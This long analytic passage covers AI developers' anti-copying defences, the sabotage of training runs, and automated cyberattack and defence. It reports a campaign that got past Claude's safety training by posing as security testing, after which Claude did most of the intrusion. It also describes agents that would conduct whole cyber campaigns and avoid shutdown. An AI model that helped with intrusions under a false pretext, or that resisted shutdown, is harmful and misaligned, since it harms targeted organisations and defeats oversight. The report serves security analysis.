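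The new method protected the teacher only modestly better than the old one. When the teacher scored 79 to 80% on GSM8K, a student trained on the new method's traces scored 47.7%, against 50.8% under the old method. In a single run at about 79% teacher accuracy, this advantage disappeared when the copier discarded the fifth of the traces with the highest perplexity. The filtering raised the student's score under the new method from 47.3% to 51.8%, slightly above the 50.0% under the old one. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced each trace judged 36 of 50 strictly valid under the new method and 31 of 50 under the old, a difference that could easily be chance.

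### What reinforcement learning undoes

All these experiments measured the student immediately after copying. A company that wants a competitive model would probably keep training it, and in September 2026 Javaheri and colleagues reported an experiment that included this further training. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths to spoil the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on those answers, and then trained the student further with reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over GSM8K and two harder mathematics tests.

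| What the student copied | Teacher's relative loss of accuracy | Student's score before reinforcement learning | Student's score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Normal answers | none | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Lightly spoiled answers | 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Moderately spoiled answers | 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Heavily spoiled answers | 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

Light and moderate spoiling harmed the student at first, but the damage disappeared once the student practised. Only heavy spoiling did lasting harm, and it came from a teacher that no customer would pay for. Javaheri and colleagues think developers would not accept even a 10% loss.

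The table is weaker evidence than it appears, because copying hardly helped this student. It reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning without any copying, so there was almost no average gain for the spoiling to remove. The evidence is somewhat stronger on Minerva, one of the harder tests, where copying added about 2.5 points and the lightly and moderately spoiled students kept nearly all of that gain.

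A second experiment had the opposite result. Llama-3.2-3B, which learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, reached 27.9% after copying normal answers and then training with reinforcement learning. It reached 22.3% with lightly spoiled answers and 21.4% with moderately spoiled ones. Both are below the 24.3% it reached with reinforcement learning alone, so copying the spoiled answers left it worse off than not copying at all. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher, and they acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work. On this evidence, "easily break" in their title is too strong for antidistillation sampling. It is not yet known whether the 2026 methods of deleting sentences or adding a module would survive reinforcement learning.

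Their finding about summaries matters more in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already show customers a summary instead of the full reasoning trace. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand summaries from GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3.6 into approximate traces, then trained Llama-3.2-3B on the results. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded GPT and Claude summaries performed about as well as students trained on the full traces. They had no full Gemini traces for comparison. The experiments covered only mathematics and small student models, but the difficulty is general, because an explanation detailed enough to help a person is also likely to help a student model.

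### The decoy tools in Claude Code

In February 2026 Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. On 31 March it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a routine update, and the code may have revealed one of these safeguards. The leak included the software that surrounds the model and provides instructions for using tools, but not the model's weights (Fortune, 2026).

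That software contains a setting labelled "anti_distillation", which is set to "fake_tools". An agent works from a list of its available tools, such as one for opening files. If someone recorded the agent's traffic to train a copy, false entries in that list could teach the copy to call tools that do not exist. *Security Deep Dive*, an unsigned analysis of the leaked code, explains that the program on the user's computer only requests the false entries. Anthropic's servers would have to create them, and the leak did not include the servers' code.

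The code is good evidence that Anthropic built at least part of a system for contaminating copied data, but it does not show that the system was running. The program would send the request only if several conditions were met. One was that a switch Anthropic controlled remotely had to be on, and it was off by default. The switch may have been on for some users, all users or none.

In the public statement reported in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, Anthropic neither confirms nor denies using the decoys. A spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that the code contained dozens of switches for features that looked finished but had not shipped.

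There is no public evidence that the decoys harmed a rival's model. It would be convincing evidence if a rival's model repeatedly called tools found only in Anthropic's decoy lists, provided investigators could rule out an ordinary error. We can infer little from the absence of complaints, because a company that complained would be admitting that it had trained on Claude's traffic.

### Has the contest escalated?

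Judging by the accusers' figures, the volume of copying has grown. Lawfare cites a Google report of an attack that used 100,000 queries, while Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. Better detection could account for part of the increase, and the companies count differently. The basic method is still to obtain accounts under false pretences and ask questions. None of the public accusations involves damage to the model being copied.

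Defenders have escalated slightly, at least in preparation. Blocking an account denies the rival some data, whereas a decoy is meant to leave the rival with a worse model. But the decoys are confined to the developer's own service, and a rival can avoid them by not copying. They are therefore much less severe than breaking into the rival's servers, and probably less severe than Marlow's false web pages, which could mislead any crawler. The exchange between antidistillation and its countermeasures took place almost entirely in research papers, and the same researchers often worked on both.

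The clearest escalation is in scope. A complaint by companies became a diplomatic dispute, and Axios suggested that the April memo could complicate President Trump's visit to Beijing. The measures promised in the memo were mild, mainly sharing information and coordinating defences, and Lawfare's writers called themselves "underwhelmed". The language has escalated more than the measures. The Washington Examiner called the campaigns espionage in a headline, although the memo describes proxy accounts and efforts to get around models' restrictions. A government may feel entitled to respond more harshly if it thinks of copying as espionage rather than as a breach of contract.

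### Who bears the side effects

Most defences against copying also harm honest customers. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps that a copier wants, so leaving out those steps harms both. Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security research and startup accounts because copiers often exploited such accounts, and the checks cause more delay for real students and small companies. Javaheri and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions foiled one attempt at distillation. The same refusal also hinders people who defend networks.

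Detection errors could be worse than a general restriction. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill, and it acknowledges that a single such prompt may look harmless. A retail chain that sends Marlow's model the same question about each of 50,000 products might fit that pattern. The chain would at least know if Marlow blocked it, and could object. If Marlow instead quietly spoiled its answers, the chain would get bad information without knowing why, and could reasonably call this sabotage once it discovered the cause.

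Spoiling a model's outputs can also harm people who have no dealings with its developer. Customers post outputs online, so spoiled text could reach other companies' training data much as deliberately poisoned web pages can. If the spoiling works, the copy's users encounter the errors. A small shop that chose the copy because it was cheap would have no way of knowing that its tool calls were faulty because the original developer had tried to sabotage whoever made the copy.

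## Telling sabotage of a training run from ordinary failure

A decoy can harm a rival only if the rival copies it, but an attacker who gets into the computers where a rival trains its models can do harm without that. The victim may see only a run that keeps going wrong. Runs often go wrong without sabotage, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang remark that the unpredictability of training helps hide sabotage.

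### Sabotage that passed for bad engineering

The closest precedent is a sabotage program that did not involve AI and whose main components date from 2005. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, analyzed it in *fast16* (April 2026) and found that it altered the arithmetic inside high-precision engineering software. The software kept running, but its results were slightly and systematically wrong.

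SentinelOne could not say for certain which software the attackers targeted. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and Symantec concludes that the attackers were targeting nuclear weapons research. In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Kim Zetter explains that engineers probably saw pressures that were too low and concluded that a design had failed when it might have worked.

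An engineer who doubts a result will usually run the calculation again on another computer. SentinelOne notes that a check on a separate system would have defeated fast16's sabotage. But fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network, so a second machine at the site was likely to produce the same wrong answer. Matching results are good evidence only if whatever corrupted the first computer could not have reached the second.

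The engineers may have suspected an ordinary bug. Fast16 contained code for up to ten builds of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older build after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers went back to an older build when their results looked odd, and that the attackers then added support for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal and says it is unclear how the engineers reacted.

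The attribution is much less firm than the finding of sabotage. SentinelOne describes fast16 as state-level work but names no state. Its main clue is a list of programs, leaked in 2017, that hackers at the US National Security Agency used to check which other intruders' tools to leave alone. The list includes fast16, with the note "Nothing to see here – carry on". That fits an American or allied tool, but proves only that the agency knew of the program. Zetter thinks the US, Israel or another ally probably made it. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, told Zetter that the evidence points to Iran as the target, though he could not exclude North Korea or Syria. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, is more definite, calling it "probably US in origin".

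Stuxnet, which Zetter attributes to the US and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium while showing operators normal readings. It worked gradually so that engineers would not find the cause, and it went undetected for three years. It was discovered only because it spread to computers elsewhere and crashed them. SentinelOne dates fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, but Zetter disputes this because Stuxnet was also in development in 2005 and the attackers installed it in Iran in 2007.

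### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented case of sabotage in AI training involves an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with a team's model training that summer. The company said that its online operations and other commercial projects were unaffected (TechNode, 2024) and that rumours of 8,000 affected chips and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

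ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), expenses and a public apology. According to a second TechNode report (2024), the company alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources.

A Beijing court has since awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

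Tian admits the interference but disputes its extent. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he said he stopped another intern's jobs by hand, about five times in ten days, because that intern kept shutting down other people's programs. Former colleagues replied in a long document that the sabotage disrupted two projects over about four months. Three people backed the document under their own names.

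According to the victims' account in 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the fault. The same code sometimes trained normally and sometimes failed. One project recovered only when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of a component that the team had been loading from a shared folder. 快科技 stresses that these are one side's claims.

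The colleagues say they found the cause by luck. On 30 July 2024 someone noticed strange changes to PyTorch, a widely used library of training code, on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine, and a day later the team found scripts in Tian's personal folder that appeared designed to disrupt training. Months of reading logs and repeating jobs had not revealed the cause, partly because the fault came and went, so when a job ran properly after a change, nobody could tell whether the change had fixed it.

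Even with an admission and the scripts, the parties disagree about whether the sabotage lasted ten days, two months or four. This may be partly because a team that has found a saboteur will be tempted to blame that person for every earlier failure. New research code fails often, and some of the trouble since March was probably nobody's fault.

In a separate case, a court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered the engineer to pay their employer about 204,000 yuan. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes it as Beijing's first criminal case over sabotaging an AI model. Both engineers worked for the company they harmed, so investigators looking only for an outside rival would have missed them.

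### Why runs fail without an enemy

The chips in a large training run exchange results at every step, so one failed chip can stop thousands of others. If each chip failed on average once in five years, to take an illustrative figure, a run on 10,000 chips would have five or six failures a day and more than 300 in two months. Developers expect such failures and regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the run can resume. An obvious crash therefore delays the run but is rarely hard to explain.

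Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because the chip produces a wrong result without an error message, and the program carries on using it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces such errors mostly to hidden defects that take effect only under certain conditions or after long use, so a faulty chip can pass a test. The study also found that the training loss, the measure of prediction error that developers watch during a run, can stay much the same while the weights drift away from their correct values.

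Other silent errors have obvious effects. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that hardware faults can cause sudden spikes in the loss, spread invalid values through the calculation or change the weights permanently. The ByteDance colleagues also describe sudden jumps in the loss, followed by jobs that quit without explanation. An engineer could not have told from the loss curve alone whether the cause was a faulty chip or sabotage by a colleague.

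Software bugs are the most ordinary cause of failure. Marlow's garbled product lists are an example, and a team that changes its code every day will introduce others. Running the same code on the same data will usually reproduce a bug.

Two healthy runs can also end with different models by chance. Developers normally start the weights at random values and shuffle the data. Even with both held fixed, rounding can make runs diverge. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but thousands of chips may combine their results in a slightly different order each time, and the rounding differences build up over many steps.

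### How much a warning sign tells you

Because most failures are innocent, sabotage may be unlikely even when a fault shows a suspicious sign. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 fault in 1,000 is sabotage, and that a warning sign appears in 40% of sabotage cases and 2% of ordinary faults. The sign is 20 times more likely under sabotage, but in a million faults it would appear in 400 cases of sabotage and 19,980 ordinary faults, so only about 2% of the faults that show it would be sabotage.

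The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of sabotage start at 1 to 999, and each independent sign multiplies them by 20. After one sign they are 20 to 999. After two they are 400 to 999, a probability of about 29%.

| Faults included, out of a million | Sabotage | Ordinary | Share that is sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Those with the first sign | 400 | 19,980 | 2.0% |
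| Those with both signs, if the signs are independent | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| Those with both signs, if the signs usually occur together | 360 | 9,990 | 3.5% |

The last row shows how dependent signs mislead. Suppose the first sign is a spike in the loss and the second is a spike in the gradient, the correction that the program applies to the weights. Altenbernd and colleagues list both among the effects of hardware faults, and one bad calculation can produce both. If the second sign accompanies the first in half of ordinary faults and 90% of sabotage cases, as the row assumes, it multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1.8, and the probability rises to 3.5%. Someone who treated the signs as independent would report 29%, about eight times too high. An automated defence program that raises ten alarms from one event could make a much larger error if it treated them as independent.

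Searching widely for signs creates a similar problem. If an investigator checks 50 unrelated signs, each of which appears in 2% of ordinary faults, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one when nothing hostile has happened. Marlow's suspicion of Teller's crawler arose in much this way. Investigators would do better to decide beforehand which signs count and to find out how often each one appears in weeks when nothing is wrong.

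The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and the result depends on it as much as on the evidence. If a developer has good reason to think that 1 fault in 50 is sabotage, perhaps because it has just found a rival's tools on its network, a single sign raises the probability to 29%. That reason has to be independent of the fault being judged, because raising the starting figure when the fault itself looks suspicious counts the same evidence twice.

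The absence of a sign is only weak evidence against sabotage. In the example, 60% of sabotage cases don't show the sign, so not finding it lowers the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 0.06%. A careful attacker would also try to avoid leaving signs that defenders are known to look for.

Direct evidence of tampering is far more informative than a collection of symptoms. Suppose an investigator finds altered training code that nobody on the team can explain, which happens in half of sabotage cases but only 1 in 100,000 ordinary faults. The discovery raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to 98%. This is roughly what happened at ByteDance, where a few changed lines of code led to an answer within a day after months of strange loss curves had proved little.

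### Checks a developer can make

Recomputing a suspicious training step takes the least effort of any response. In experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, Altenbernd and colleagues found that recomputing the latest step after a monitor flagged it effectively limited the damage. This repairs a temporary error whatever its cause, so the run can continue while someone investigates. It also helps identify the cause, since an error that recurs on different machines probably comes from the code or the data, while one that disappears suggests a hardware fault or chance. Neither result rules out sabotage, because an attacker could have changed the code or could interfere only occasionally.

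Continuous protection adds more overhead. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines monitoring with repeated calculation of a model's most vulnerable parts. The method kept training close to normal when the researchers deliberately introduced errors, and it lengthened runs by 1.65% to 6.76%, which would add one to four days to a 60-day run. They tested models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, so the overhead could differ at full scale. The method is designed for accidents, and an attacker who can edit the training code could presumably switch it off.

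A developer could instead recheck steps at random. If an attacker has corrupted 1% of the steps, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a corrupted one. In a run of a million steps, recomputing that sample adds only 0.03% to the computation, although each recheck also needs the weights and data from just before the step, which take up a lot of storage. Random checks work poorly against rare tampering. If only 100 of the million steps are corrupted, 300 checks have about a 3% chance of including one.

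Repeating the whole run is the most thorough test of the computation, but it roughly doubles the cost. The two models will not match exactly, so the developer needs to know how much healthy runs differ, which small models can show roughly and at lower cost. If Marlow trained a small version of its model five times and the scores stayed within half a point of one another, luck would be a poor explanation for a six-point fall. If the full repeat matches the original run, that rules out the machines as the cause but not the data, because both runs used the same data.

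Repeating a calculation on other hardware can rule out a defective chip. Ruling out sabotage as well requires the kinds of separation that fast16 showed to be important. The second system needs its own network, its own administrators and software installed from a trusted source, because a spare rack in the same data centre may carry the same infection. Few developers could keep a second large cluster idle just for these checks. A small isolated one that can recompute selected steps is more realistic, though someone has to maintain it, and moving data in and out is slow by design.

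A developer can also compute a fingerprint of each code and data file, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. The fingerprints are stored where the training team cannot edit them. When a run fails, a program can check the files in use against the stored fingerprints in minutes, which might have saved ByteDance's engineers months. In their document, they allege that the scripts restored the dates and permissions of altered files, but a fingerprint depends on a file's contents, so the check would still have detected the changes.

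Matching fingerprints rule out unrecorded changes to stored files. They do not catch material that was already bad when the developer recorded it, such as poisoned web pages or a harmful change that a colleague approved by mistake. They can also miss tampering that happens after the computer has loaded a file. Fast16, for example, changed programs in memory and left the stored copies alone. The main difficulty is staying disciplined, because researchers who adjust their code many times a day have to record every version.

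Access records show which account logged in to a machine, when, and with what permissions. They can rule out a suspect who had no access and connect a change to an account. They don't show that the account's owner made the change, because someone may have stolen the password, and an administrator may be able to edit the records. Strict permissions and logging also slow down research and show staff that the company does not entirely trust them. In its report, 凤凰网科技 nonetheless concludes that teams sharing code and machines cannot rely on trust alone.

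### Missing sabotage and replying to an accident

A developer who mistakes sabotage for ordinary failure keeps paying for a damaged run, and the attacker keeps their access. The engineers also waste time, which may be the attacker's only aim. Albright thinks fast16 was meant to waste time and resources and lower morale. A damaged model that appears to work normally could also reach customers before anyone discovers the problem.

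A developer that mistakes an ordinary failure for sabotage may, as Marlow did, attack someone who did nothing and start a real conflict. Suspicion is harmful even without retaliation. Zetter reports that Stuxnet continued to harm Iran's programme after its discovery because engineers had lost confidence in their computers and equipment. A developer that treats every crash as hostile could harm itself in much the same way, even without an attacker.

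How sure a developer needs to be that a training run was sabotaged depends on what it plans to do in response. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and would save $5 million if there were sabotage. The investigation is worthwhile if the probability of sabotage is above 1%, so one sign that raises the probability to 2% is enough. Now suppose that retaliating after an accident does ten times as much harm as retaliating after real sabotage does good. Retaliation then makes sense only if the probability of sabotage is above 10/11, or about 91%, and the developer would also have to be confident that it had identified the right culprit.

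If the chance of sabotage is 2%, Marlow should save its logs, restore the last good checkpoint, change its passwords and keep investigating. These steps do little harm if the cause turns out to be a supplier's file format, and they limit the damage if it doesn't. The decision is harder at intermediate probabilities, around 30%, because further checks may take weeks and a real attacker could use that time to do more damage or remove the evidence. Cutting off outside access and moving the run to clean machines would be expensive, but it would protect the developer without harming anyone who might be innocent.

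## Judging what automated attackers and defenders can do

The time a developer can spend investigating a suspicious failure depends on how quickly a real attacker could do more damage and how quickly the developer's engineers could shut the attacker out. AI systems can now do much of the work of both attack and defense, though they have had more practice at some parts than others.

### A contest without people

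On 4 August 2016, seven computer systems in Las Vegas attacked one another and defended themselves with no human help. This was the final of the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran with nearly $4 million in prizes. DARPA wanted machines that could find software flaws, then write and install patches, all in real time. It hoped such machines might one day end the attacker's usual advantage.

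Each system looked after the same set of programs, usually 15, for 96 rounds. It could patch its own copies, and it could earn a bonus by proving that it could break into a rival's copy. It received a score for each program in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability, from 0 to 1, measured whether the program still worked properly. Without it, a system could have achieved perfect security by replacing every program with one that did nothing. Security was 2 if no rival could break in and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rewarded attacks and rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the system could break into.

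Patching could therefore lower a program's score. Suppose a patch works but slows a program enough to lower its availability to 0.8. Ignoring the attacking bonus, the patched program earns 160 points whether or not a rival has a working attack. Unpatched, it would earn 200 if no rival has one and 100 if at least one does. If the chance that at least one rival has a working attack is p, the unpatched program earns 200 − 100p on average and the patched one earns 200 times its availability, so the patch raises the expected score only if availability stays above 1 − p/2.

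*The only winning move*, by the security blogger fuzyll (2016), analysed the scores that DARPA released. Its table implies that at least one system had a working attack in 259 of 1,422 cases (18%), counting each program in each round as a separate case. At that rate, a patch that reduced a typical program's availability by more than about 9% would have lost points on average.

fuzyll estimated that a system that did nothing throughout the contest would have scored 258,500 points and come third, which was worth $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 out of a possible 568,800. Mayhem gained its entire lead over the hypothetical idle system in the first 30 rounds, and did nothing for roughly the last 30 because it was receiving data too slowly. The estimate for the idle system may be too high, since it may miss attacks that would have worked on unpatched programs but never scored because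 every real opponent had patched in time.

Some systems seem to have done themselves more harm than their opponents did. In one round, a system called Rubeus scored 744 points, while a system that did nothing would have scored 2,800. Attacks alone can't explain the gap, because Rubeus would have kept 1,500 points even if rivals had broken into all 15 of its programs, as long as the programs still worked. The rest of the loss must have come from lower availability, probably caused by its own patches or a technical fault.

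It's hard to tell whether the defenders improved with practice. At the worst point, seven of the 15 programs had an exploitable flaw. By the 39th round none did, and the number then stayed between one and four for most of the day. But the set of programs also changed between rounds, so the later ones may have been harder to break. The machines could still do impressive work. An organiser quoted in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016) described one of them analysing a program it had never seen, finding a flaw and patching it within five minutes.

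### Finding and repairing flaws in 2025

The systems of 2016 worked on simplified programs and predated modern language models. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software of the kind that hospitals and energy companies depend on (*ATLANTIS*, 2025). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) call it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws (*SoK*). Entrants searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws, and earned the most points for fast, accurate patches. Unlike in 2016, they did not attack one another.

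In the final in August 2025, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. By comparison, companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a single flaw.

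These totals pool the work of seven systems, so a defender who ran only one of them would presumably have found fewer flaws. Twenty of the 63 flaws also went unrepaired, and an attacker may need only one. If a company relies on ten programs, each with one serious flaw, and its defence system has a 68% chance of repairing each flaw, it has about a 2% chance of repairing all ten. If the chance per flaw were 95%, the chance of repairing all ten would be about 60%. An attacker would miss some of the remaining flaws, and many of them would be of no use to it.

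The contest also did not test the difficulties a real defender faces after writing a patch. A team scored when it submitted a patch. It did not have to install the patch on computers in use, such as a hospital's during working hours, and no opponent studied the patch to look for a way around it.

### What attackers have automated

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is still the best-known real attack of this kind. The group behind it, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state with high confidence, got past Claude's safety training by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. It targeted about thirty organisations, not all of which it broke into. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from looking for weaknesses to copying out data. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write in *When AI Agents Attack* that this compressed months of skilled effort into a few days.

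The 80 to 90% attributed to Claude probably counts tasks rather than hours. If people still did 10 to 20% of the original hours of work, one after another, the operation could have gone only five to ten times faster, even if Claude's share took no time. Three months of work would still have taken nine to eighteen days, and the reported gain is larger than that. The tasks left to people may have been short decisions. A campaign like that can move very quickly while people still choose the targets and approve the important steps.

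More ordinary attackers have since taken up similar tools. In late November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, using widely available hacking software that ran on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. So most organisations currently face faster and more persistent versions of familiar attacks, and fixing known weaknesses still helps.

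### The UK test of December 2026

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a better idea of what the strongest models can do. AISI builds simulated company networks and tells a model to take control of part of one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test called The Last Ones, which uses a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in.

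AISI then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The NCSC helped review its security, and nobody deliberately added a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
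|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

The times and costs come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence for such a small sample, because a model with a true success rate below 78% under these conditions would produce a streak that long less than one time in twenty. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an account of the test by the news site Thesis9.

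AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks. Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote in July that the most advanced systems still struggled with long-term planning and recovering from errors, but that judgement already looks out of date. Other testing supports this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set of tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

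Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real target. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker would have after gaining a foothold. The network was also small, had no real users, and ran software without the latest security updates. However, AISI describes the results as a lower bound, because a larger budget or some human guidance might have improved them.

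AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. This matters a lot when judging what a customer could do with the public version, which OpenAI released with tighter restrictions. It matters less when judging what a rival developer or a state could do, because whoever holds a model's weights can choose how to restrict it. In a conflict between AI developers, each side would have its own models with the safeguards off.

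The most important limitation is the absence of defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intrusions and responding to them. Suppose, for illustration, that a good security team had a 5% chance of catching the intruder in each hour. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would escape notice 11% of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours 45% of the time, and one lasting 5.3 hours 76% of the time. Under that assumption, a faster attacker is much more likely to escape notice, although a model that hurries may also be easier to notice in any given hour.

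Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Mythos Preview, an older model, struggled to get into a hardened and actively defended environment when AISI tested it. Nobody has published the same test for the Astra models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are a reason not to assume that an older model's limits still hold.

### What a highly autonomous agent would have to do

Breaking into one network is only part of a cyber campaign. In Just Security, researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, define "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" as systems that independently conduct whole campaigns at the level of the most sophisticated criminal groups and state hackers. At a minimum, such an agent could carry out an operation that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. As an example of this scale, they cite the 2015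 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside government networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people.

No publicly known system has met that definition. The group in the 2025 campaign relied on people for part of the work. The Astra models worked alone on Zero Energy, but only for hours, towards one narrow goal, and with no need to stay hidden. A sustained campaign also requires an agent to set up its own servers, coordinate many copies of itself, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down, none of which AISI's test measured.

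However, the gap has narrowed since the institute's researchers proposed the definition. They thought such agents could be technically feasible before the end of the decade, partly because leading models had gone from near zero on expert-level challenges in mid-2025 to a 60% success rate by late that autumn. OpenAI now rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical", a rating for models that can, among other things, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. AISI says its results support that rating. Models now look closer to meeting the part of the definition about technical skill than the part about running an operation for months.

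Governments are making plans before the full capability exists. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US promises agents for both defence and disruption. Britain is planning Cyber Shield, in which attacking and defending agents would work together to find weaknesses and protect against them, possibly without human intervention, according to Computer Weekly. The British plan concerns the country's own networks, but an agent that is good at finding weaknesses there could also find them abroad, and a rival cannot easily check how it is being used. An article in Just Security questions whether states would accept a ban on such agents and proposes narrower restrictions.

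### Whether speed favours the attacker

An attacker must find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and install it everywhere the flaw exists. AI can speed up all of these steps, but not equally.

The table gives a rough calculation of where the delay in patching lies. It assumes that both sides learn of a flaw at the same moment and that the attacker needs 15.4 hours to do damage, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's median for the whole of Zero Energy. It compares a patch that takes engineers five days to write with one that takes 45 minutes, the average in DARPA's final. The installation times are invented.

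| Writing the patch | Testing and installing it | How long the attacker has to do damage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 7 days | 11.4 days |
| 45 minutes | 7 days | 6.4 days |
| 45 minutes | 1 day | 9 hours |
| 45 minutes | 4 hours | none |

Once a machine can write the patch in 45 minutes, writing it even faster helps little. A defender who takes a week to install the patch would cut the total time by less than half a percent if it were written instantly. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC accordingly advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours, according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a summary by the IT firm KBY Technologies.

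Installing patches is slow for much the same reason that patching lost points in 2016. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers can automate more freely because they get a clear signal when they succeed and may lose little when they fail. Defenders often have no such signal, and they work on systems that people are using. A bad patch could cut off a company's remote staff, the kind of disruption defenders are trying to prevent. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's remark that a board might see little difference between disruption caused by a defender and disruption caused by an attacker. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which takes time.

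Defenders have an advantage before an attack begins because they can search their own software for flaws without hiding. In April 2026, Anthropic gave companies that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports a speech in which the NCSC's head said that by November major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but those attacks used old weaknesses, so the two findings are compatible.

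AI therefore seems to favour whoever finds a flaw first, and then the attacker until the defender installs the patch. A well-funded developer that controls its own software and can update it in hours may benefit overall, but a small hospital or an unpaid maintainer of open-source software probably will not. The cost of the AI itself gives neither side much of an advantage, since the median break-in on Zero Energy cost about as much as one task in DARPA's final.

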